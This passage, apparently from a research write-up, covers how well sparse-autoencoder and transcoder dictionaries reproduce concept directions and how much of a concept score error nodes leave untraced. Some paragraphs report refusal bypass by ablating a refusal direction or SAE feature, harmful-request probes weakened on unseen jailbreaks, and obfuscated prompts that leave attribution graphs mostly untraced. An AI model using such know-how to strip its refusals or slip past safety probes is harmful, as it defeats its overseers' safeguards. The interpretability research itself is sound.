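The coverage is ‖ŵ‖², which equals the squared cosine similarity between w and ŵ. The unsquared cosine makes the coverage look higher than it is. A cosine of 0.9 leaves 19% of the squared length of w uncovered, and a cosine of 0.7 leaves 51%.

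### Why coverage needs k and a baseline

A coverage figure can't be interpreted without k, the number of dictionary vectors used. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so any 2,304 linearly independent dictionary vectors can reproduce every possible direction, including a random one. Coverage of 95% would therefore be striking if it took only 5 vectors, but uninformative if it took 2,000.

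Plotting coverage against k, alongside the same curve for random directions, is more informative. If 16,384 dictionary vectors pointed in random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space, the best single vector would typically cover less than 1% of a random direction, and the best 20 would cover roughly 10%.

Real dictionary vectors are concentrated in the parts of activation space where activations vary most. A concept direction probably lies there too, because researchers compute it from activations, so the dictionary may cover it better than a random direction for reasons unrelated to the concept. A stricter baseline would be the difference between the average activations of two arbitrary sets of texts.

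Even high coverage at a small k can be hollow. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that nearly unrelated sets of decoder vectors can each rebuild the same direction perfectly. To see how, take a direction v, a perpendicular direction u, and two dictionary vectors that are each 80 degrees away from v:

d₁ = 0.17v + 0.98u

d₂ = 0.17v − 0.98u

Adding the two vectors, each scaled by about 2.9, cancels u and leaves exactly v. Coverage is therefore 100% with k = 2, although neither vector is very similar to v. Replacing u with a different perpendicular direction gives a second pair that also covers v completely, yet the cosine similarity between a vector from one pair and a vector from the other is only 0.03. Large coefficients are one warning sign, so it helps to report them along with the coverage. Here they total 5.8 for a vector of length one.

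### Length and the concept score

Measuring coverage by length treats all directions in the activation space alike, but activations vary far more along some directions than others. Naihin and Stambler point out in *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) that a few outlier dimensions make some residual stream vectors far longer than the rest. If the part of the probed direction that the dictionary doesn't cover lies along such a dimension, it can have a large effect on a probe even when it is small.

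The concept score splits into two parts, w · x = ŵ · x + r · x. Let C be the covariance matrix of the activations on the texts of interest. The variance of the whole score is w′Cw and the variance of the remainder's part is r′Cr, where the prime marks a transpose. This suggests a second measure:

variance-weighted coverage = 1 − r′Cr / w′Cw

In a made-up example, 99% of w's squared length lies along a direction in which activations have a variance of 1. The other 1% lies along a direction with a variance of 400, and the two vary independently. The dictionary reproduces the first part and misses the second, which is the remainder. The variance of the score is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 400 = 4.99, and the remainder accounts for 4 of that. Coverage is therefore 99% by length but about 20% when weighted by variance. Conversely, a long remainder adds little to the score's variance if activations hardly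 vary along it.

Dividing up the variance is less simple when the two parts of the score are correlated:

w′Cw = ŵ′Cŵ + r′Cr + 2ŵ′Cr

If both parts have a variance of 4 and their covariance is −3, the score has a variance of 2. The remainder's part has twice the variance of the score, so the variance-weighted coverage is −100%. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the coefficients that minimise r′Cr instead of the length of r, which makes the last term zero. The usual search algorithms still work if the researcher first multiplies w and every dictionary vector by the square root of C. However, the resulting list depends on the texts used to compute C.

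For a difference of means, ordinary coverage is also the fraction of the gap between the two classes' average scores that the approximation keeps. The gap is w · (μ₊ − μ₋), and replacing w with ŵ multiplies it by ŵ · w, which equals the coverage. An approximation with 60% coverage therefore keeps 60% of the gap on the texts used to compute the direction. How well it separates the classes also depends on how widely the scores spread within each class. For a logistic regression probe, coverage does not generally equal the fraction of the gap kept.

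### Testing what the approximation does

One way to test the approximation ŵ is to use it in place of w to classify new texts or steer the model, and then do the same with the remainder r. If r alone classifies almost as well as w, the short list of features has probably left out something relevant, even if coverage is high. The list may still be right, because a model may represent the same concept in several places, and both ŵ and r may pick it up. In steering tests, ŵ and r need to have the same length, or the shorter one will look weaker just because it is short.

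Checking that the chosen features are active on texts with the concept is also useful. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an SAE can learn a decoder vector that points in the right direction while the matching feature almost never activates, because only a limited number of features can be active at once and others outcompete it. Such a feature adds to coverage but gives no evidence of how the model represents the concept on a real prompt.

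### Measurements on real directions

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, give the clearest curve of coverage against k, the number of features used. They computed a refusal direction in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat as the difference between the mean activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. They then trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each and identical settings, one on web text and one on chat conversations. For each k, they selected the k features whose average strength differed most between the two sets of instructions, refitted the coefficients and measured the relative squared error, which is 1 minus the coverage.

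The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to do better than a single feature of the chat SAE. Yet the two differed less at reconstructing activations. On chat data, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance and the web-text SAE 75%. This is a good example of critics' warning that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still represent a small difference between them badly.

The same study is evidence against the stronger claim that dictionaries trained on activations are the wrong basis for directions. The chat SAE was also trained on activations, and its three most important features were easy to interpret. Two were active at the end of harmful requests, and the third, with a negative coefficient, was active at the end of harmless ones. Removing the decoder vector of the SAE's best-aligned feature from the model's activations bypassed refusals slightly better than removing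 the refusal direction itself. Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for an SAE to learn a feature for them. They trained only one SAE per dataset, on a very small model, so the size of the effect may not generalize.

Rajaram and colleagues compared steering vectors between classes of image with random vectors. The steering vectors needed fewer than 100 of about 32,000 SAE features for a good approximation, far fewer than the random vectors needed. Neurons made a worse dictionary than SAE features. Just 20 features were enough to steer about as well as the full vector, even though they didn't match it closely. The comparison with random vectors is open to the objection about crowding, because both the steering vectors and the dictionary came from image activations.

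Results for text vary a lot between concepts. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, used gradient pursuit to approximate a refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini. Removing a two-feature approximation stopped the model refusing at least as well as removing the original direction. Performance was best with four features and got worse with more, although more features should cover more of the direction. According to the post, the result may not be robust, partly because it rests on 100 requests and a single model as judge. For sycophancy, a three-feature approximation steered Phi-3 less effectively than the original direction, and no small combination of features reproduced the effect in the Gemma models.

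Task vectors have been even harder to reconstruct from dictionary features. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* reports that passing task vectors through the SAE in Phi-3 Mini considerably weakened the antonym vector and destroyed almost all of the English-to-Spanish vector's effect. This is weak evidence about coverage, because encoders handle directions badly for reasons unrelated to the decoder vectors. A later test by Kharlapenko and colleagues on Gemma-1 2B gives stronger evidence because it used gradient pursuit, which works directly with the decoder vectors. They set targets of 5 and 20 features, and neither list kept enough of the task vectors' effect.

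The refined lists worked, but only after their coefficients had been adjusted to improve performance on the task, so those results don't measure coverage. A short list of features can also steer better than the vector it came from. In Google DeepMind's 2024 update, a single feature from the anger vector's list steered better than the vector itself.

In the same update, Lewis Smith compared dictionaries from SAEs trained on a one-layer model with different numbers of active features per token, using the same search algorithm for each. The dictionary trained with about 99 active features gave the best reconstructions, even when the search was limited to far fewer. A random dictionary of the same size did very badly. An SAE trained with many active features per token may therefore work better for describing a direction with only a few features.

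### Probes built from dictionary features

Much more evidence comes from comparing a probe trained on a few SAE features with an ordinary probe trained on the full activation. Researchers usually measure performance by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The broadest comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), covers 113 classification tasks on Gemma-2-9B. Its SAE probes are logistic regressions trained on the 16 or 128 features that differ most between the classes. The researchers tested whether adding these probes to five ordinary methods would improve results if the method with the best validation score were chosen for each task. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance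 fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also brought no overall gain when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar deficit in 2025. They trained probes on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests, then tested them on different datasets with unseen jailbreak prompts. The ordinary probe had a nearly perfect AUC, above 0.999. A probe on the best single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted the training data well but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

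The performance gap between a probe on SAE features and an ordinary probe doesn't measure coverage, because the feature probe uses the feature strengths that the encoder computes, while coverage concerns the decoder vectors. The feature probe may do worse because the encoder missed a feature or because the researchers selected the wrong ones. It may also have learned a different direction from the ordinary probe. Equal performance wouldn't prove high coverage either, since nearly perpendicular directions can separate the same classes.

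Smith and colleagues removed some of this ambiguity by training probes on the SAE's full reconstruction of each activation, without selecting features or limiting their number. These probes scored only 0.0018 lower than probes on the original activations when the test data resembled the training data, but 0.048 lower on the new datasets. The reconstruction keeps nearly everything a probe needs in familiar conditions. The information it loses seems to matter for generalising, though the training might also have produced a direction that relies more on spurious clues.

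These studies also show how far a concept can spread over a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes kept improving as they added features, and that SAEs with more active features per token gave better probes. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) cite that work as showing that the gains level off only at around 500 features. They gave their own SAE probes 1,024 features, even though they trained probes on as few as 1 to 10 positive examples, where a few well-chosen features might have been expected to be enough. They also found that an SAE with about 262,000 features performed worse than one with 16,384, perhaps because it had fewer features active at once.

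SAEs that reconstruct activations equally well can differ in how well their features match concepts. Naihin and Stambler trained SAEs on Qwen3-8B that all explained about 77% of the variance, but modified one so that its encoder's match scores depended less on the activation's length. Across eight classification tasks, the average accuracy of the best single feature was 66.7% for the standard SAE and 81.3% for the modified one. The difference shrank to 9.4 points with five features. They attribute most of the difference to features that the standard SAE never learned because it had used its capacity on features that responded to unusually long activations.

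### Feature splitting and absorption

When a dictionary covers a direction poorly at a small k, the concept may be missing from it, or may be spread over many features. One common cause of this spread is feature splitting, in which an SAE learns many narrow features instead of a single broad one. The wedding prompts activated two features for the word "wedding" or "weddings", with strengths of 63 and 37, and a third for the second half of the word.

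A made-up case shows what splitting does to coverage. Suppose a dictionary has no general "insult" vector but has many narrow ones, for insults about intelligence, appearance and so on. Each has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the general direction, and whatever else it contains is perpendicular to the rest. Combining k of them in equal amounts gives a coverage of

0.25k / (0.25k + 0.75)

One narrow vector covers 25% of the direction, three cover 50%, nine cover 75%, and 27 cover 90%. As the list grows, the part the vectors share adds up, while the parts specific to each partly cancel. A researcher who stopped at three might wrongly conclude that the dictionary lacks half of the concept. They could correct this by extending the list or by reading the labels, since a list of 27 features is long but still understandable when all of them concern insults.

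Narrow features can also fail unexpectedly on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it was not active on the French phrase. A probe that relied on this feature would seem to detect a concept when tested in English, but would only be detecting the English phrase.

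Absorption is a related problem, in which a general feature fails to activate on some examples because a more specific feature already includes its direction. Suppose that the insult vector is (1, 0) and the word "idiot" adds (0, 1) for its particular meaning. An SAE could use two features on this word, but training rewards fewer active features. The SAE may therefore learn a single "idiot" feature that writes (1, 1), up to scaling, which gives an equally good reconstruction with the insult feature off.

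Absorption can occur without lowering coverage. The dictionary still contains the general insult vector, which reproduces the insult direction perfectly with k = 1. But on a text that calls someone an idiot, the concept score is high and the insult feature is inactive. A researcher who traced only that feature would find nothing on this prompt, despite 100% coverage. Comparing the feature's strength with the concept score over many texts would expose the problem, and the gaps should be concentrated on particular words.

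Splitting and absorption also depend on the particular dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that when researchers retrained an SAE with about 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B from a different random start, only 30% of the features reappeared. Two dictionaries might cover a direction equally well with different lists of features. A coverage figure therefore applies only to the dictionary it was measured on, and repeating the measurement on a second dictionary would show how far to trust the list.

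### Transcoder dictionaries

None of these studies measured how much of a concept direction the decoder vectors of a transcoder or CLT can reproduce, although attribution graphs usually rely on these dictionaries. The figures for residual stream SAEs don't apply to these dictionaries, because a transcoder is trained to reconstruct only one MLP's output.

Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on transcoder features for five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, because those models had no public SAEs. But such a probe uses only how strongly each feature activates, not the decoder vectors, so it shows what the encoder can detect at the MLP's input.

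Anyone who needs the coverage for a transcoder will probably have to compute it. Pooling the transcoders of several layers gives the search more vectors to choose from, which raises the coverage of every direction, meaningful or not. If the vectors were random, pooling 22 layers of 16,384 features each, instead of using one, would raise the coverage of a random direction at k = 20 from roughly 10% to roughly 16% in Gemma-2-2B. The random directions used as a baseline should therefore be tested against the same pool as the concept direction.

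## Error nodes: how much of the concept score has no traced source

A dictionary can cover a concept direction perfectly and still miss much of what the model computes on a particular prompt. The missed activity contributes to the concept score and appears in the graph as error nodes. These are separate from the remainder, which is the part of the direction that the dictionary doesn't cover. The trace stops at every error node, so a reader of the graph needs to know how much of the score comes from them.

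### Computing an error node

Every layer and token has one error node. To compute it, a researcher runs the original model on the prompt, records the MLP's true output y at that place, and subtracts the dictionary's output ŷ for the same activations:

ε = y − ŷ

Since y = ŷ + ε by definition, adding ε back restores the true output, however poor the dictionary is. If no features were active, the dictionary would output only constants and the error nodes would hold nearly all of the MLPs' output, but the edges would still add up to exactly the right concept score.

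An error node has no inputs, even though the error ε depends on what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, which both the MLP and the dictionary read. This dependence runs through the MLP's nonlinear neurons, which the dictionary was supposed to replace. Without a linear description of that dependence, the method can only treat ε as a fixed vector. Every path traced backwards therefore ends either at an embedding, which corresponds to a word of the prompt, or at an error node, which gives only a location, such as layer 9 on the word "platform".

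### How much errors add to the score

The direct contribution of an error node to the concept score is

ε · J w

where J w is the concept direction carried back to the place where the error enters. The result depends on the angle between the two vectors as well as on the size of the error. If J w has length one, an error of length 10 that is perpendicular to it adds nothing, while an error of length 2 that points the same way adds 2. So a dictionary's overall reconstruction error, which measures only size, is a poor guide to how much of a concept score it leaves unexplained.

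Dividing the sum of the error nodes' contributions by the score gives their net share. In the earlier made-up example, errors supplied 3.5 of a score of 10, or 35%. This share can mislead badly when contributions cancel. Suppose that one error node adds 40, another subtracts 38 and the features add 8. The score is again 10 and the errors' net share is only 20%, but in absolute terms they account for 78 of the 86 units, or 91%. If features instead add 5 and errors subtract 4.9, the score is 0.1 and the errors' net share is −4,900%.

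Absolute values avoid such absurd results but introduce a bias. An error node combines everything the dictionary missed at one place, so opposing parts cancel before the absolute value is taken. Opposing features don't cancel this way because each is counted separately. The absolute share therefore tends to understate the errors, and it seems best to report both figures.

For a probe, it also helps to compare the errors' contribution across the two classes. If errors add about 3.5 to the scores of both toxic and harmless texts, they don't contribute to the gap between the classes. If they add 3.5 to toxic texts and subtract 1 from harmless ones, 4.5 points of the gap have no traced source.

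### Completeness and replacement

Direct contributions don't include errors that affect the score through features. A feature might add 6 to a toxicity score, but if most of that feature's own input comes from an error node, the trace ends one step further back. Ameisen and colleagues define two scores that account for the whole graph, both based on the influence calculation they use for pruning.

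Let A be the matrix of edge weights after the same rescaling as for pruning, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, and so on for longer ones, so the total influence of each node on each other node is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. One way to picture this is as a random walk that starts at the target and moves backwards, choosing each source with a probability equal to its rescaled edge weight. The walk stops when it reaches an embedding or an error node. The replacement score is the probability that it stops at an embedding. In the words of *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), it is the fraction of end-to-end paths that run "entirely through feature nodes".

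The completeness score is more lenient than the replacement score. It averages the share of each node's inputs that does not come from errors, weighting each node by its influence on the target. A path that passes through four features before reaching an error gets credit for those four steps in the completeness score, but adds nothing to the replacement score.

Take a graph with a single feature. The concept score draws 60% of its input from the feature, 10% from embeddings and 30% from errors. The feature draws half its input from embeddings and half from errors. Then

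replacement = 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4

completeness = (1 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.625

Only 30% of the direct input comes from errors, but 60% of the influence begins at them.

Both scores normally have the next token's logit as the target. Recomputing them for a concept score changes only one row of the matrix:

1. Compute the edges into the concept score from every node that writes before the probe reads. Take absolute values and rescale them to sum to one. Call this row a.
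2. Keep the existing rows for the features below the probe.
3. Compute each node's influence on the concept score as a(I − A)⁻¹.
4. Add up the influence of the embeddings to get the replacement score. For completeness, average the error-free shares as above, giving the concept score a weight of 1 and each feature a weight equal to its influence.

The constants have no nodes, so they drop out of the rescaling, and a researcher should report them separately if they are large. The pseudocode from Ameisen and colleagues weights each logit by its probability and every other node by zero, so a program that adds a concept node but keeps those weights would still score the graph of the next token.

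Both scores use absolute values, so they measure influence, not signed contribution. A replacement score of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the graph explains 60% of a concept score.

### Scores for next-token graphs

Ameisen and colleagues report scores for example graphs of the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model completes with "telephone". With a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With per-layer transcoders of the same total size, completeness was about the same, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37.

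Path length probably explains most of this difference. If about 80% of the influence survives each step, longer paths are more likely to run into an error. On another prompt, a capital-city analogy, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. This gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the per-layer transcoders, both close to their replacement scores. The estimate is rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that a probe in an early layer may get a better replacement score than a logit just because its paths are shorter.

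Pruning makes the untraced part larger. When Ameisen and colleagues counted pruned nodes as errors, their graph for an acronym prompt had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 (their default) and 0.58 with 27. Anyone who publishes a small, readable graph of a concept score should therefore report the graph's scores before and after pruning.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) give more recent figures for open models in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They built up to 200 graphs per dictionary from passages of 8 to 20 tokens whose next token the model predicted correctly.

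| Model | Dictionary | Median replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | CLT | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoders | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoders | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Transcoders | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Transcoders | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | Transcoders | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Transcoders | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Transcoders | 0.40 |

In both families, the scores fall as the models grow. For the larger models, half or more of the influence on the next token starts at error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues also found higher reconstruction error on their larger model. The error was 11.5% for their largest CLT on the small model and 21.7% for their largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though the Haiku CLT had three times as many features and more of them active per token.

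*CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a library for training CLTs, reports higher scores. Its dictionaries for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B reach a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95. The gap between 0.8 and 0.66 for the same Llama model may come from the dictionary or from the prompts. One of the library's examples, "The opposite of 'large' is", is much simpler than a random web passage.

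A high replacement score does not guarantee a good explanation, either. Shabalin and Piotrowski also built graphs from the model's own neurons. A graph that includes every neuron has no error nodes, so its replacement score is exactly 1, but neurons are the units that sparse dictionaries were meant to improve on.

### Why a concept score may do worse, or better

None of these figures is for a concept target, where the untraced share could be smaller or larger. It could be smaller for a probe in the middle of the model because the paths to it are shorter. It could be larger because training a dictionary reduces the total error across all directions, not specifically the error along w. If a concept is rare in the training text, the dictionary may reconstruct most of an activation and still leave a large error along the concept direction. That may be what happened to refusal in the web-text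 SAE for Qwen1.5.

Palit and colleagues may have used the same open CLTs that scored 0.66 above. They acknowledge that their graphs do not show features the CLT omits or merges. If their graphs also scored 0.66, about a third of the influence on their toxicity scores would have no traced source, but the true figure could be quite different. Finding out would take little work, because the four steps above need only the graphs they have already built.

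An average error share from ordinary prompts can also hide much higher error on the prompts that matter most. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. In the attribution graph, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace where the refusal features came from. They attribute this to the text being unlike what the CLT had seen in training. This is a problem for auditing a probe that detects harmful requests, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write strange text on purpose. I expect the probe's graph to be least complete on those prompts.

 

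### What the errors contain

Whether a better dictionary would shrink the error nodes depends on what they contain. Most of the evidence on this concerns SAEs, whose errors cover a whole activation rather than just one MLP's output, so it may not fully transfer to transcoders.

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2025) tried to predict an SAE's error from the activation it was reconstructing. A linear map could predict only about half of the error. They hypothesize that the predictable half contains features the SAE has not yet learned, and that the SAE itself introduces much of the rest. In support, they found that the unpredictable part contained fewer unlearned features and that SAEs trained on it did worse. Inserting SAE reconstructions into the model also made its predictions worse, and the unpredictable part accounted for a proportional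 share of that damage.

Choosing features by gradient pursuit instead of with the encoder reduced the unpredictable part of the error only very slightly. Predicting that part linearly from the outputs of sparse autoencoders in earlier layers reduced it more, which fits the idea behind cross-layer transcoders that some of what a layer contains is carried over from earlier layers.

The predictable half of the error might let a researcher trace the concept score back past an error node. If ε is roughly Lx for some fixed matrix L, where x is the MLP's input activation, then its contribution to the concept score is roughly x · (Lᵀ J w). This is another linear function of the residual stream, so it can be traced further back like any other target. However, a matrix that predicts the error may not describe how the model produced it.

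Errors also affect the output more than their size suggests. In 2024, researchers replaced a model's activations with either SAE reconstructions or random vectors equally far from the originals. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. SAE errors therefore lie in directions the model is unusually sensitive to, though a concept direction may not be one of them.

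A worse reconstruction can also go with a better model of the behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear correction for their output. This method reconstructed MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but it matched the model's next-token predictions more closely. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs*, the dictionary with the best completeness and replacement scores had a slightly larger reconstruction error than one of the others (0.167 against 0.162).

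*What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a post from June 2025, used SAE features and error nodes to study how Gemma-2 2B makes a verb agree with a subject on the far side of a relative clause. Removing the residual stream's error nodes completely destroyed the circuit's performance. The later layers may have failed only because activations without their errors are unlike anything those layers normally receive, so the result doesn't establish that the errors held essential grammatical information. The same doubt would apply if removing a probe's error nodes made its score collapse.

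### Errors that came from the software

The circuit-tracer bug that inflated error nodes affected skip transcoders, the kind with a skip connection W. For these, the correct error is

ε = y − (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + Wx + c)

Until version 0.3.1, released on 14 January 2026, the library left out the skip connection's contribution, Wx, when it computed the error, so Wx was counted as error. If features supplied 5 units along the concept direction, the skip connection 4 and the true error 1, the error node would have held 5 units instead of 1. Hanna and colleagues list graphs of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 made with skip transcoders as affected. In those graphs, the error nodes and their outgoing edges were too large, so completeness and replacement scores computed before the fix need recomputing.

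The same release fixed a smaller problem with the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models. Their transcoders were not trained on the first four tokens, which are the same in every prompt, so the library should have set the errors at all four to zero, but it had done so only for the first.

### What frozen attention leaves out

A graph with no error nodes could still miss the most important part of a computation. Error nodes represent only what the dictionary failed to reconstruct in the MLPs. Attention patterns are frozen at the model's actual values, so they produce no error even though the graph doesn't explain them. Completeness and replacement scores don't measure this gap.

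Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list of options, which is correct but unhelpful because it doesn't show how the model chose that option over the others. Concept scores read at the last token of a text have the same problem.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of this. How strongly a head attends from one token to another depends on a score, which is a product of the activations at the two places:

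attention score = x_q · W x_k

Here x_q is the activation at the token that is looking, x_k is the activation at the token it looks at, and W is a fixed matrix for that head. If SAEs rewrite both activations as sums of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

zᵢ zⱼ × (dᵢ · W dⱼ)

with further terms for constants and errors. The largest terms show which features at the two tokens drew the head's attention. In the multiple-choice example, heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer.

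In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found features for the name of an aunt or uncle on the word "Sally", and removed them only from the calculation of where certain heads attend. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

To identify which attention heads carried each edge, the method uses SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders. Each edge then crosses only one layer, whereas the number of possible routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Two alternatives that replaced or decomposed the attention outputs accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs. With SAEs, however, edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only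 for the prompt being studied. The method also explains a head's attention score for one token, but the final attention pattern depends on the scores of all tokens relative to one another. Finding out why a head did not attend to other tokens still takes manual inspection.

A second approach gives attention its own sparse features. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, few of them active at once, that each write along a single direction. In April 2026, the interpretability platform Neuronpedia began offering graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include both Lorsa and transcoder nodes (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). For each Lorsa node, the site lists the features and feature pairs that contributed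 most to where it attends. But a sparse replacement for attention introduces its own errors, so a graph with Lorsa nodes could have a lower replacement score than an ordinary one and still explain more.

Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. Across ten pruned graphs, accounting for 90% of the attribution between features took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original GPT-2. A concept score would be easier to trace through attention in the retrained model, but the graph would describe that model and not the original, and we would first have to show that a probe trained on the original works on the retrained one.

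## Whether the graph explains the direction or the dictionary's approximation of it

Rewriting a concept direction w as an approximation ŵ and a remainder r splits the concept score in two:

w · x = ŵ · x + r · x

Carrying a vector backwards through the frozen model is also linear, so the edge from any feature s splits too:

zₛ(dₛ · J w) = zₛ(dₛ · J ŵ) + zₛ(dₛ · J r)

Edges from embeddings and error nodes also split into a part for ŵ, the dictionary's approximation, and a part for r, the remainder. Tracing the full direction w therefore gives the same direct edges as tracing ŵ and r separately and adding the results. A researcher who traces only ŵ gets a graph for the score along ŵ instead of w.

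The difference between the concept direction and the dictionary's approximation of it can be large. For example, suppose a residual stream has three dimensions and the concept direction is w = (0.8, 0.6, 0). On one prompt, one feature adds (5, 0, 0), another adds (0, 0, 2), the embedding adds (0.5, 1, 2) and the error node adds (0, 5, 0). The two features' decoder vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so their best approximation of w is ŵ = (0.8, 0, 0), and the remainder is r = (0, 0.6, 0).

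| Source | Edge to w | Edge to ŵ | Edge to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature writing (5, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Feature writing (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Error node | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

The graph traced from the probed direction w has a concept score of 8 and shows that 3 of it comes from the error node. The graph traced from ŵ, the dictionary's approximation of w, has a score of 4.4, with nothing from the error node. This second graph looks complete, but it omits 45% of the concept score for w.

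The error may well go the same way in real cases. After a least-squares fit, the remainder is perpendicular to every dictionary vector on the list, so the listed features can't add to its score directly through the residual stream. Most of the remainder's score must come from unlisted features, embeddings, attention heads and errors. Leaving out the remainder can therefore remove the parts of the score that the dictionary explains worst.

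A researcher who traces ŵ and r separately has to add each feature's edges to the two before pruning. If a feature has an edge of 5 to ŵ and −5 to r, the two edges cancel and the feature has no direct effect on the concept score, but pruning each graph separately would probably keep it in both as one of the strongest nodes.

### Starting from features instead of the approximation

Tracing the listed features themselves, rather than the vector ŵ, opens further gaps. If the list has coefficients aᵢ, the target is the sum of aᵢzᵢ. The amount by which it misses the concept score is

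w · x − Σ aᵢzᵢ = r · x + Σ aᵢ(dᵢ · x − zᵢ)

The last term is the error from replacing decoder vectors with encoder vectors. When a feature is inactive, zᵢ is zero, so all of aᵢ(dᵢ · x) is left out.

In the example, the first feature has a strength of 5, so the target would be 0.8 × 5 = 4 instead of 4.4. On another prompt with the same embedding and error but neither feature active, the target would be 0 and there would be nothing to trace, although the concept score would still be 4.

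Sometimes a feature matters because it is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues describe features for well-known people that suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why a model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know why the "can't answer" features are inactive, but by default a graph shows only active features. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A direction for whether a model knows the answer would probably have a negative coefficient on "can't answer" features, and a graph that starts from the active features would leave them out. Tracing w would keep everything the model wrote along the direction, but it would still miss the same kind of suppression further upstream.

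An active feature with the right label may also be the wrong one to trace. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a model that was asked for the colour of grass. Two features in its middle layers were active on the same word, and both seemed to represent green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other left it unchanged. The second feature turned out to concern colour codes. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

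The two features differ in which later features they feed into. Anthropic tested whether this information helps predict which of several similar features will steer a model. In 10 groups of features, it improved the average rank Claude Opus 4.7 gave the right feature from 0.446 to 0.355, where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. The gain is modest, but the same analysis should work for any vector in the residual stream, so a researcher could use it to compare w, ŵ and r. If r feeds into features that ŵ doesn't reach, the approximation has probably lost something the model uses.

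### Exact sums and real mechanisms

Tracing w itself avoids these gaps at the target, but the nodes upstream are still dictionary features. With per-layer transcoders, the edges from one MLP's features, constants and error always add up to

(MLP output) · J w

This total is a property of the model on that prompt, so it would be the same with any dictionary, but how it is divided among features depends on the dictionary.

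One step further back, the dependence is greater. An edge into a feature uses the feature's encoder vector, which is the dictionary's guess at what the MLP responds to. With f for the MLP and g for its transcoder, the error node guarantees that, on the traced prompt,

f(x) = g(x) + ε

If the input then changes by a small amount δ, the MLP's output changes by about F δ, where F is the Jacobian of f, the matrix of its derivatives. The transcoder's output changes by G δ, where G is the Jacobian of g, and ε stays fixed. F and G can differ even if ε is zero, so a graph can account for a concept score exactly and still be wrong about what caused it.

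*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology. The graph primarily explains the replacement model, and it applies to the original model only if the two work alike.

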